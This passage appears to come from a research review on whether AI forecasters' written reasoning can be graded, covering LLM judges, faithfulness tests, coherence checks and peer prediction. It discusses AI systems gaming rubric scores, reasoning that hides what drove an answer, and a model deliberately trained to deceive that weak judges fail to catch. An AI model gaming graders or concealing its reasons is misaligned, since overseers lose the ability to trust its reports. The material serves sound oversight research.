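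A judge's scores can be unsafe to use uncorrected even when they agree closely with people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examines how often a biased judge leads researchers to find a difference where none exists. On rating scales, this risk was still high when the judge's reliability was .90, and it returned to normal only above .99.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. The EQM method sets its weights using thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, which are a better check than a small trusted set. If GPT-4o consistently misreads a pattern, the pattern will predict accuracy poorly and LASSO will give it little weight. This protection works only if new rationales resemble the ones used to set the weights.

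### Limits of the evidence

A written rationale may not contain the forecaster's real reasons. People leave out hunches they can't put into words, and sometimes they settle on a number first and find arguments for it afterwards. This is mainly a problem for someone who wants to know how the forecaster thinks or to correct a mistake in the reasoning. A score based on the rationale can still predict accuracy even if the real reasons are missing.

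The correlations also don't show that adopting the patterns makes people more accurate. The ACE organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, so Karvetski and colleagues could look at cause and effect by comparing 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The training raised scores on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based, two of the habits it taught. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, averaging −0.12 with training and −0.13 without. Earlier research on the tournament had found that training improved accuracy, so this smaller sample may have missed a real benefit. The comparison still shows that people can learn to write rationales with more of the recommended patterns while their forecasts improve little or not at all.

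The people who wrote these rationales could not have tailored them to the sixty patterns, because nobody had drawn up the patterns yet. The tournament's organizers had told some of them only that they would be judged on how well they followed its training guidelines. A forecaster who knew the patterns could mention the deadline and tone down the confident language in a minute, without changing the probability. An AI system could learn to do the same if its developers rewarded high scores. Even without that reward, the weights come entirely from rationales by people, and those by AI systems may differ in ways that make the weights less accurate.

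## Grading the reasoning of AI forecasters

The few studies that have graded AI forecasters' reasoning suggest that models that forecast better also tend to write better reasoning. The ministry needs grades that can separate one model's good forecasts from its bad ones, and there is much less evidence that grades can do this.

### Fluent writing and shared mistakes

Karvetski and colleagues found the EQM score most useful for spotting the worst rationales from tournament participants, who often write carelessly. AI models seldom write that badly. In a forecast memo, a current model will usually cite past cases, mention an objection and admit uncertainty, even if its probability is poor. If few of its rationales fall in the bottom third of EQM scores, most are in the range where a higher score is barely associated with better accuracy.

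Grades would also be less reliable. If AI memos differed half as much in quality as the reports in the earlier example, the variance between them would fall from 4 to 1, and the ICC from .40 to about .14. Correlations with accuracy would shrink too. If the spread in scores halved and nothing else changed, the EQM score's correlation of .19 for single forecasts would drop to about .10.

LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes as the models they grade, and this may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge built on a GPT model may give high grades to clinical text containing errors that GPT models tend to overlook.

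Choosing a different judge may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found similar overlap in errors across 73 other panels of judges, which varied in prompts, model families and providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, even when instructed to avoid misreadings that the other judge's maker had warned about.

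A judge can also be too harsh. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves. This is unsurprising, since a judge that would get a question wrong will sometimes mark the right answer wrong. But it is a problem for anyone using a weaker model to check a stronger one.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the number

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *RFEval* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as reasoning that supports the same position as the answer throughout and influences what follows. To test for this influence, researchers insert a different argument and see whether the model changes its later reasoning or its answer.

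The reasons a model gives often leave out what influenced its answer. In one common test, researchers slip a hint about the answer into a question and check whether the model discloses using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, disclosed using the hint less than 20% of the time. The reasons these models give still reflect what influenced them more faithfully than those of models not trained to reason this way.

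*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small model, EF-8B, on 354 forecasting questions, each with a set of news articles. The researchers removed one article at a time and measured how much the probability and the reasoning changed. If the reasoning were faithful, the articles that moved the forecast most should also have changed the reasoning most. Over 1,303 removals, the rank correlation between the two changes was only .215. At that correlation, the article that moved the forecast more would also change the reasoning more in about 57% of pairs. Noise probably lowered the correlation somewhat, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the researchers averaged only three runs per version.

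The ministry could try the same check on its memo by removing the early trial from the system's material and asking for a new forecast. If the forecast stayed at 15%, the trial probably mattered less than the memo implies, unless another document reported the same result. Officials who want to correct a forecast need to know this, because fixing a flaw in the written argument may not change the forecast.

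### Reasoning grades in Prophet Arena

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared AI models' reasoning as well as their accuracy. They run Prophet Arena, a benchmark with questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news summaries and market prices and returns a probability with a short rationale. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports.

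On a sample of 100 events, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 grade the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- how well the model chose its sources
- how well it drew evidence from them
- how well it combined and weighed the evidence
- whether its probability followed from its argument
- whether it recognised uncertainty and counterarguments

The table sets these grades beside each model's Brier score on the full set of events.

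| Model | Average grade | Grade for combining evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 3.88 | 4.14 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 3.93 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 3.39 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 3.73 | 3.69 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 3.61 | 3.26 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.19 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 2.93 | 0.194 |
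| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 2.43 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 2.32 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 2.29 | 0.219 |

Models with higher grades had better (lower) Brier scores, with a correlation of −.87 calculated from the figures in the table. Much of this correlation comes from the three models at the bottom. Among the other eight, it is −.61, which could be due to chance with so few models, especially as three of them are versions of GPT-5.

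The grades also bunched together on the easier criteria. Among the top eight models, the grades for sources, evidence and uncertainty each varied by only about 0.3 points, while those for combining evidence varied by 1.2. The grade for combining evidence was also more closely related to the Brier score in this group, with a correlation of −.78. That figure is risky to rely on, because it comes from singling out one criterion after seeing the results. But it makes sense that competent models would all cite sources and admit uncertainty, and differ mainly in how well they weigh what they find.

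These correlations compare forecasters with one another, and better models tend to be better at almost everything, so a mathematics test might rank the 11 models in much the same order. The ministry has one memo from one model, so it needs to know whether that model forecasts more accurately when its reasoning gets a higher grade, which Yang and colleagues do not report.

Yang and colleagues tested whether asking for more structured reasoning improved the forecasts, and found no significant change for any model. Brier scores ranged from 0.019 better to 0.014 worse than with the usual prompt. The researchers suspect that the structured answer mostly summarises a forecast the model would have made anyway.

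One of their examples shows that a rationale may reveal little about the probability attached to it. Before a football match between Real Madrid and the Saudi club Al Hilal, GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning, allowing for its line-up problems and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same sources and mentioned the same difficulties, but gave Madrid 79% because it put more weight on the absence of Al Hilal's top scorer. Both arguments are reasonable, and a grader would struggle to decide which deserved the higher mark.

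To check the judge, people graded 170 rationales without seeing which model wrote them or what grades the judge had given. Their grades differed from the judge's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point. This is limited evidence that the judge grades well. If most grades are 3s and 4s, as the averages suggest, a judge that gave every rationale the same middling grade would also come close. Yang and colleagues don't report an ICC or a kappa, which would account for this. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did not obviously favour itself, as it ranked eighth.

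Models with similar accuracy can also differ in the quality of their reasoning on problems with known solutions. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning behind their most confident answers. Phi-4-Reasoning got 79% of these answers right and its reasoning scored 70 out of 100, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 77% right and its reasoning scored 88. GPT-4o-mini was given the correct answers, so the gap in reasoning scores was not simply a result of it mistaking right answers for wrong ones.

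### Comparing forecasts with what mattered in hindsight

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence at the forecast level, using a benchmark of 345 questions that have already resolved. A model forecasts each one as if on an earlier date, and the software hides every article published after that date.

The researchers tested six models on 120 of the questions. They discarded a model's forecast if the question had opened before the model's training data ended, because the model might remember what happened. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that remained.

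After a question resolves, an AI agent that knows the outcome reconstructs which events led to it and which articles reported them. Each forecast can then receive up to three scores. The first is for the answer, and the second is the share of the forecast's sources that also appear in the reconstruction. If the model drew a graph of causes and effects, the third is how many of the five most important events the graph contains. An event counts only if the two descriptions are similar and the dates are within seven days of each other.

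| What the model used | Correct answers | Key events found |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 58.7% | – |
| Its own knowledge and a causal graph | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | – |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Search and a causal graph, one day before the question resolved | 74.7% | 14.4% |

Search made the models considerably more accurate, but drawing a graph did not. They got 361 of 525 forecasts right with search alone and 338 with search and a graph. The gap is small, and chance may account for some of it. Chi and colleagues think that the graph helps a model find important events, but that the model must still weigh them, which is harder. Similarly, analysis of competing hypotheses improved British analysts' assessment of the evidence but not their final probabilities.

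Correct forecasts did have better support, though mainly when models both searched and drew a graph. With both, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts appeared in the reconstruction, compared with 48.0% for incorrect ones. Correct forecasts also included slightly more of the key events (10.8% against 8.0%). Each model's averages imply that only about one point of the 15-point gap in sources can be explained by better models having both better sources and more right answers. Most of the gap is therefore between correct and incorrect forecasts by the same model, a kind of evidence that Prophet Arena lacks.

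However, the result is fragile. With search alone, the gap in sources was only 2.2 percentage points (63.7% versus 61.5%). One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, tended to cite more relevant sources when it was wrong. The gap could also come from easy questions rather than good reasoning, because heavy news coverage makes both the answer and the relevant articles easier to find.

The reconstructions have faults too. Human reviewers checked 492 events, accepted 336 and rejected 113 for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the claim. They could not decide on the other 43. The agent also knew the outcome and may have preferred articles that pointed towards it. A forecaster who leaned towards the correct outcome by luck would then seem to have chosen better sources.

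Nobody can produce such a reconstruction for the vaccine question until it resolves, but researchers can use old questions to test other ways of grading. They could have a judge grade each rationale as it stood on the simulated date, then check whether high grades went to the rationales that had identified the key events. If they did, the judge would be rewarding more than good prose, and the ministry would have some reason to use it on the memo.

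### Strong science and weak forecasts

A forecast about a new vaccine depends partly on understanding the science. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how much such understanding helps. Their question set, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The results below are for advances made after each model's training data ended.

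GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance, but only 49% of the time when predicting whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. None of the six models exceeded 53% on these date questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

The models also had to propose their own solutions to scientific problems, which an LLM judge graded out of 10.

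| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the proposal | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Novelty of the proposal | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Similarity to the method that worked | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Correct yes-or-no forecasts | 52% | 49% |

Someone grading these proposals for detail and originality would have seen a great improvement from the older model to the newer one, but the yes-or-no forecasts did not improve.

In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a class of drugs strengthens the pain relief from morphine in mice without worsening its side effects. It answered no, because such a new and narrow finding had a low base rate. That answer was wrong, and the model then answered yes to an altered version of the claim that contradicted the real result. Forecasting courses recommend starting from a base rate, and a grader using EQMs would probably have given the first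 answer credit for statistical reasoning.

The example is somewhat unfair to the model. Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from published results, so 43% of the claims were true, far more than would be true of equally narrow claims invented at random. A model that applied sensible base rates would therefore say "no" too often. AI systems have done much better on the broader questions in ForecastBench, and models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better on CUSP.

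Given the same evidence on 100 advances in AI research, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. However, the people took part after many of the results had come out, and may have remembered some of them despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

### Forecasts that show their arithmetic

Most AI forecasters collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then state a probability. A reader can't see how much each piece of evidence contributed. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, developed a procedure called AuditForecast that makes the model show this. The model first calculates a base probability from data, if possible with a standard quantitative method. It then lists factors that the base probability leaves out and gives each a multiplier, which is above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below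 1 if it makes it less likely. The procedure combines them by the formula

final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …,

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p.

In the vaccine memo, six successes among 40 programmes give a base probability of 15%, or odds of 0.176. If the system gives the encouraging early trial a multiplier of 2 and the virus's fast mutation a multiplier of 0.4, the final odds are 0.176 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.14, which is a probability of 12%. If the system left out mutation, the answer would be 26%. An official who knows little about vaccines might not notice the missing factor, but could ask a specialist whether the very short list of factors leaves out anything important.

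The procedure requires the model to check that each factor is not already part of the base probability. For example, if most of the 40 earlier programmes had also done well in early trials, the vaccine's own early trial adds little, and its multiplier should be close to 1. The model must also check that the factors are independent of each other, because multiplying two versions of the same evidence would count it twice.

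Cao and colleagues tested the procedure on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, including 831 for GPT-5.4. The procedure improved GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi. The market prices scored 0.149 and 0.106, respectively. The two other models in the study also improved. Because the study compared the same model with and without the procedure, it is better evidence that a change in method improves accuracy than a correlation between grades and accuracy would be.

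It is less clear which part of the procedure helps. Removing either check, or letting the model combine the factors in prose, made the Brier score about 0.005 worse, but this test used only 37 questions, far too few to establish a difference that small.

The final probability follows from the multipliers, which removes one way for a rationale to be unfaithful. But the model still produces the multipliers, so it could start from an answer of 15% and generate values that lead to it.

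After some questions about stock prices had resolved, an LLM judge compared the factors in the model's forecasts with what had happened. It found that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size, and that the model overstated factors more often than it understated them. The model also left out things it could have known. Only about half of the forecasts for 22 April included news of a ceasefire involving Iran as a factor, although the news had driven a broad rise in share prices before that date and the model's search notes often mentioned it. A passing mention in an ordinary prose forecast could easily have hidden that omission.

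The judge had information on how prices had moved, so hindsight may have biased its verdicts. Cao and colleagues also do not test whether a reader can use the reports to identify the more accurate forecasts in advance. Share prices suit the method unusually well, because standard formulas give the chance that a price will cross a threshold. The base probability for a vaccine ten years away instead depends on a list of 40 programmes that someone had to choose.

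### Tradecraft standards for AI text

Intelligence analysts have begun to ask whether AI-written reports can meet the standards that apply to their own. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), an early statement by a US intelligence analyst, considers the standards on distinguishing evidence from judgments and on assessing alternatives. To distinguish evidence from judgments, an AI tool would have to cite documents that an analyst can open, mark exact quotations, and keep facts apart from interpretation. If a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those facts before calling the driving evasive. It would also have to explain why each alternative was less convincing than the main judgment.

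McMahon chose these two standards because they seemed easy to test with a simple AI tool, but he reports no results. He also proposes adding a paragraph on AI to ICD 203 that would require analysts to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain the reasons, evidence and confidence behind it. That would keep a person responsible for every report, but an analyst who could not have judged the question without the tool has little independent judgment to rely on.

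Two years later, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that current tradecraft has no way to validate a machine's judgment. She worries that analysts will give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Her article, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), recommends that reports disclose what AI contributed and which prompts the analyst used. Pfaff also wants more training, audits of mistakes, more use of structured analytic techniques, and several AI models instead of one. The evidence for structured techniques and multiple models is weak, given the experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses and the overlap in models' errors.

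Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research topic from a US Air Force intelligence unit, asks how to verify that a model's summaries comply with ICD 203, but does not answer the question. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) finds that most research in its field stops at drafting reports and does not check whether they would pass as verified intelligence. It describes one evaluation in which models wrote well-structured drafts for the early stages of an investigation, but none produced an acceptable report on who was behind a complex cyberattack.

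No published study appears to have tested whether ICD 203 grades of AI-written forecasts predict their accuracy. In a fairly simple test, researchers could ask one model for memos on questions that resolve within a few months, have people grade the memos before the answers are known, and compare the grades with the forecasts' Brier scores. If the true correlation were .16, the correlation found for the EQM score on the 2025 questions, a study with about 300 independent questions would have an 80% chance of detecting it. With three graders per memo, working at the pace of the SWARM graders, who graded 16 reports a day, the grading would take about 56 working days.

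## Testing estimates against each other and against other forecasters

An official who can't judge the vaccine memo's argument can still compare its 15% estimate with the same AI system's answers to related questions, which should be consistent with it, and with other forecasters' estimates. Neither comparison requires waiting for the outcome or knowing much about vaccines, but both can miss a mistake that affects all the numbers alike.

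### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose officials ask the system in one session how likely the vaccine's developer is to start a large trial next year, and in another session how likely it is not to. The system answers 60% and 50%. If each probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 when that outcome happens, a trader who sells both bets takes in 1.10 and pays out 1.00, because exactly one of the outcomes must happen. The guaranteed profit of 0.10 measures how badly the two answers conflict.

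Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that they do so exactly when no set of bets against them guarantees a profit. A set of bets that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book.

A failed coherence check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The true chances of the two events must add up to 100%, so at least one of the system's answers is off by five points or more. Passing the check proves much less, because answers of 99% and 1% can be coherent and still badly wrong. If the true chance of the first event is 15%, a forecast of 99% has an expected Brier score of 0.83, compared with 0.13 for a forecast of 15%.

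Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. GPT-4o then expanded these into sets of logically related questions. It could write the opposite or a paraphrase of a question P, or combine two questions, P and Q, into "P and Q", "P or Q", or "Q, if P happens". A language model scored the pairs for relevance, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another step discarded sets whose wording didn't match the intended logic. The forecasting models then answered every question separately.

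The researchers did not use the plain profit of 0.10, because it treats 60% and 50% the same as 1% and 89%. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the second conflict is worse. Giving 89% to "no" implies 11% for "yes", which is eleven times the stated 1%. Their trader instead deals with a market whose prices respond to trades. Moving a price from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. For answers of 60% and 50%, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 55% and 45%, which earns about 0.01 either way. In general, if the system gives p to an event and r to its opposite, the sure profit is

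−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

For 1% and 89% the profit is about 0.06, nearly six times as much. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the opposite-question checks built from the forecasting sites.

All the base questions had resolved, so the researchers could compare each model's average profit with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that less coherent models tended to be less accurate.

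| What the check requires | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P and its opposite add up to 100% | .60 | −.36 |
| A paraphrase gets the same answer | .57 | .13 |
| P is no likelier than something it implies | .51 | .21 |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | .68 | .54 |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | .14 | −.24 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | .20 | .02 |
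| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | .20 | .63 |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | .92 | .71 |
| The same rule for three events | .78 | .75 |
| P equals the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | .20 | −.11 |
| All checks combined | .62 | .49 |
| *For comparison: errors on a general knowledge test* | .55 | .38 |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, but the correlation for the simplest check, on opposites, changed sign between them. With only eight underlying models, some of the variation must be luck. The test in the last row has nothing to do with forecasting, yet it predicted accuracy almost as well as the combined profit did, so general ability probably explains part of the other correlations, as it may in Prophet Arena. A second measure, which compares the incoherence with ordinary sampling error, did better, with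 combined correlations of .85 and .66.

### What later coherence tests found

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 newer models on share prices. They asked each model for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, using 14 overlapping questions per stock, each in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's answers, per unit staked across all 14. At least one of the 14 probabilities must be wrong by at least that much. This minimum error averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

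The models' rankings on coherence and accuracy correlated at .91, but stock returns may be an unusually favourable case. Hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's return, so a sensible forecast stays close to past frequencies, which are coherent. Incoherent answers are therefore nearly always bad, and a forecaster can rarely be both coherent and badly wrong. That can happen much more easily with a vaccine forecast, where a system that overlooks the virus's fast mutation could give perfectly coherent answers that are each too high.

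The way questions are asked also affects coherence. GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the prompt included a remark such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions at once. Officials testing a system should therefore ask each question in a separate session, since a system that can see all the questions can make its answers fit together without knowing any more about the subject. This may be why simple checks hardly distinguish the models in Prophet Arena, where Yang and colleagues found that most models did very well on two such checks.

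Coherence checks work as well for distant events as for near ones. Andrews and Sarkar asked about the return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and could calculate the profit immediately. It averaged 0.7 to 0.8 points at each distance. Paleka and colleagues have likewise published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making incoherent forecasts coherent also makes them more accurate. They replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's corrected prices. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably better on other checks or on accuracy.

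A conflict between two estimates rarely shows which number to change. Suppose the system gives a hepatitis C vaccine a 25% chance within five years but only 15% within ten, which is impossible. The smallest correction sets both to 20%. If the true chances are 15% and 25%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 5% and 15%, the ten-year forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

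In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured how several corrections affected GPT-5.1's forecasts for nearly 1,600 ForecastBench questions.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Incoherence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent | 2.8% better | All |
| A language model without special training | 4.0% worse | All |
| Average of ten forecasts on the same question | 6.6% better | About half |
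| A trained model that reads the forecasts and the reasoning | 9.3% better | 82–90% |
| The same model without the reasoning | 2.7% better | – |

Two of these methods achieved perfect coherence, and one of them made the forecasts worse. Most of the best method's advantage came from the written reasoning, presumably because an argument about the five-year question may contain evidence that the system did not use when it answered the ten-year one. But the reconciling model was trained on questions with known answers, so coherence alone can't be credited for its success. The plain correction had helped the British intelligence analysts far more, probably because their probabilities were further from adding up to 100%.

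A related check looks at how a forecast changes while a model reasons. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of its own next revision, because it would already have made the change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure violations of this rule with a regression:

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant.

If forecasts that start at 70% end at 75% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 25%, M is 0.25, and the model tends to become more confident in its initial view. Many models showed this pattern, and those with higher M scores made less accurate forecasts. As with the other checks, a model can easily get a good score for bad reasons, for example by never changing its forecasts, which gives a perfect score of zero.

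### Scoring against a stand-in

Other forecasters can provide an outside standard, which coherence checks lack. The simplest way to use them is proxy scoring, which calculates the usual squared error but replaces the outcome with a stand-in, such as the median forecast of a respected panel. Its main advantage is speed, since forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome. A participant in the project that first identified superforecasters recalls in the blog post *the forecasting proficiency test* that identifying them took nine months, because separating skill from luck requires about 100 questions.

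The method's strengths and weaknesses follow from a short derivation. Let t be the true chance of an event and p a forecast of it. The stand-in q varies by chance around a mean of t + b, with variance v, where b is the panel's bias. Write the gap between forecast and stand-in as

p − q = (p − t − b) − (q − t − b).

Squaring this gives the squares of both brackets and a cross term. The bracket that contains q averages zero, so the cross term does too, provided that the panel's chance errors are unrelated to the forecast. The expected loss is therefore

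(p − t − b)² + v.

The variance is the same for every forecaster, so noise in the panel doesn't change their expected ranking. Bias can change it, because the forecast with the best expected score is then t + b instead of t.

A real outcome is also a stand-in of this kind, with zero bias and a variance of t(1 − t). Substituting these values into the formula gives the expected Brier score given earlier. A good panel is much less noisy than an outcome, but its bias is unknown.

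Scoring against this kind of panel is much less noisy than scoring against outcomes. It took 36 questions with known outcomes to tell the earlier 10% forecaster, who was right, from the 30% forecaster. Four questions would be enough with an unbiased panel whose median has a standard deviation of ten points. But if the panel's median averages 20%, the two forecasters tie. If it averages more than 20%, the worse forecaster scores better, and adding questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

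### Questions that never resolve

Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to questions whose answers nobody will ever know, such as the earlier one about how much the large vaccine trial would have raised the chance of a vaccine if the ministry had paid for it. The ministry recruits two panels of forecasters with strong records and keeps them apart. Each forecaster estimates the effect and earns a prize that shrinks as the squared distance between that estimate and the other panel's median grows.

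Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the careful work, and that this work leads to the same answer whoever does it, the others can win only by doing it too. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

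The argument fails if forecasters expect the other panel to be wrong. Someone who has read an obscure but important study, and doubts that the other panel has seen it, will score better by ignoring the study. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, so that few facts remain private. They also acknowledge that friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance.

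The first experiment asked about outcomes that later became known, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. The 1,284 participants were randomly split into three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, while the control group could win only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well, with median errors of −0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better, compared with −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

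This shows that people try about as hard for a peer-based prize as for an ordinary one. It doesn't show that the forecasters closest to the panel are the most accurate, which is what the ministry would need. The panel's members were also competing for accuracy prizes, an incentive they would lack on a question that never resolves.

In August 2020 the researchers ran the full method. They had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately, and their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 agreed closely, with a correlation of .83. Nobody can check those effects directly, but later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. The studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective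 single policy.

The teams also forecast total deaths, which could later be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These forecasters had excellent records and a strong incentive to agree, and they were collectively much too optimistic. A proxy score based on their median would have penalised anyone whose forecast was closer to the truth.

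*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range risks and for judgments that have no agreed test. Reciprocal scoring may be the best available incentive for such questions. But seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey after the COVID-19 study admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, usually by a small amount.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

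Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, tries to remove the reward for following the majority. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

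Suppose the ministry asks 100 specialists whether the early vaccine trial is strong or weak evidence. Thirty say "weak", but the average prediction was that 15% would. The score for "weak" is ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. If the average prediction for "strong" was 85%, that answer scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, although most specialists chose it.

The formula rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. A specialist who finds the evidence weak has some reason to believe colleagues do too, and so to expect the answer "weak" to be more common than other people predict. Answering honestly therefore gives the specialist the best expected score. This reasoning assumes that everyone starts from the same general beliefs and differs only in personal evidence.

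Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. Greater honesty is useful where people have a reason to lie, but the study is weaker support for using the method to judge forecasts, because a specialist can honestly report a mistaken opinion. If nobody in the group knows that the virus mutates quickly, no formula applied to their answers will reveal it.

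### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted these ideas to language models. They judge a model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, which they call the expert, to predict what a peer wrote about the same question. The score is

ln(probability of the peer's answer after reading the model's answer) − ln(its probability before).

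If the expert gave the peer's answer a 1% chance beforehand and 4% afterwards, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. A good answer should help the expert predict the peer's answer even when the peer is wrong, since someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. The expert doesn't need to be as capable as the models it helps to evaluate, or be able to tell whether their answers are right.

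The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. An ordinary LLM judge with 7 billion parameters did worse in the same role.

They also used the scores to evaluate models on about 37,000 exam-style questions. Averaged by subject, the scores correlated with accuracy at .50 overall, about .80 in mathematics and biology, .02 in the humanities, and −.56 in general knowledge. These differences are discouraging for the ministry because political and medical forecasts depend on much more than structured reasoning.

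Peer prediction worked best when the expert was weak. For single answers, its correlation with correctness was .19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −.16 with one of 7 billion, while an LLM judge of 7 billion reached .24. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. Peer prediction is therefore most promising for models far stronger than any trusted judge, where ordinary grading is least reliable. In these tests, the judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

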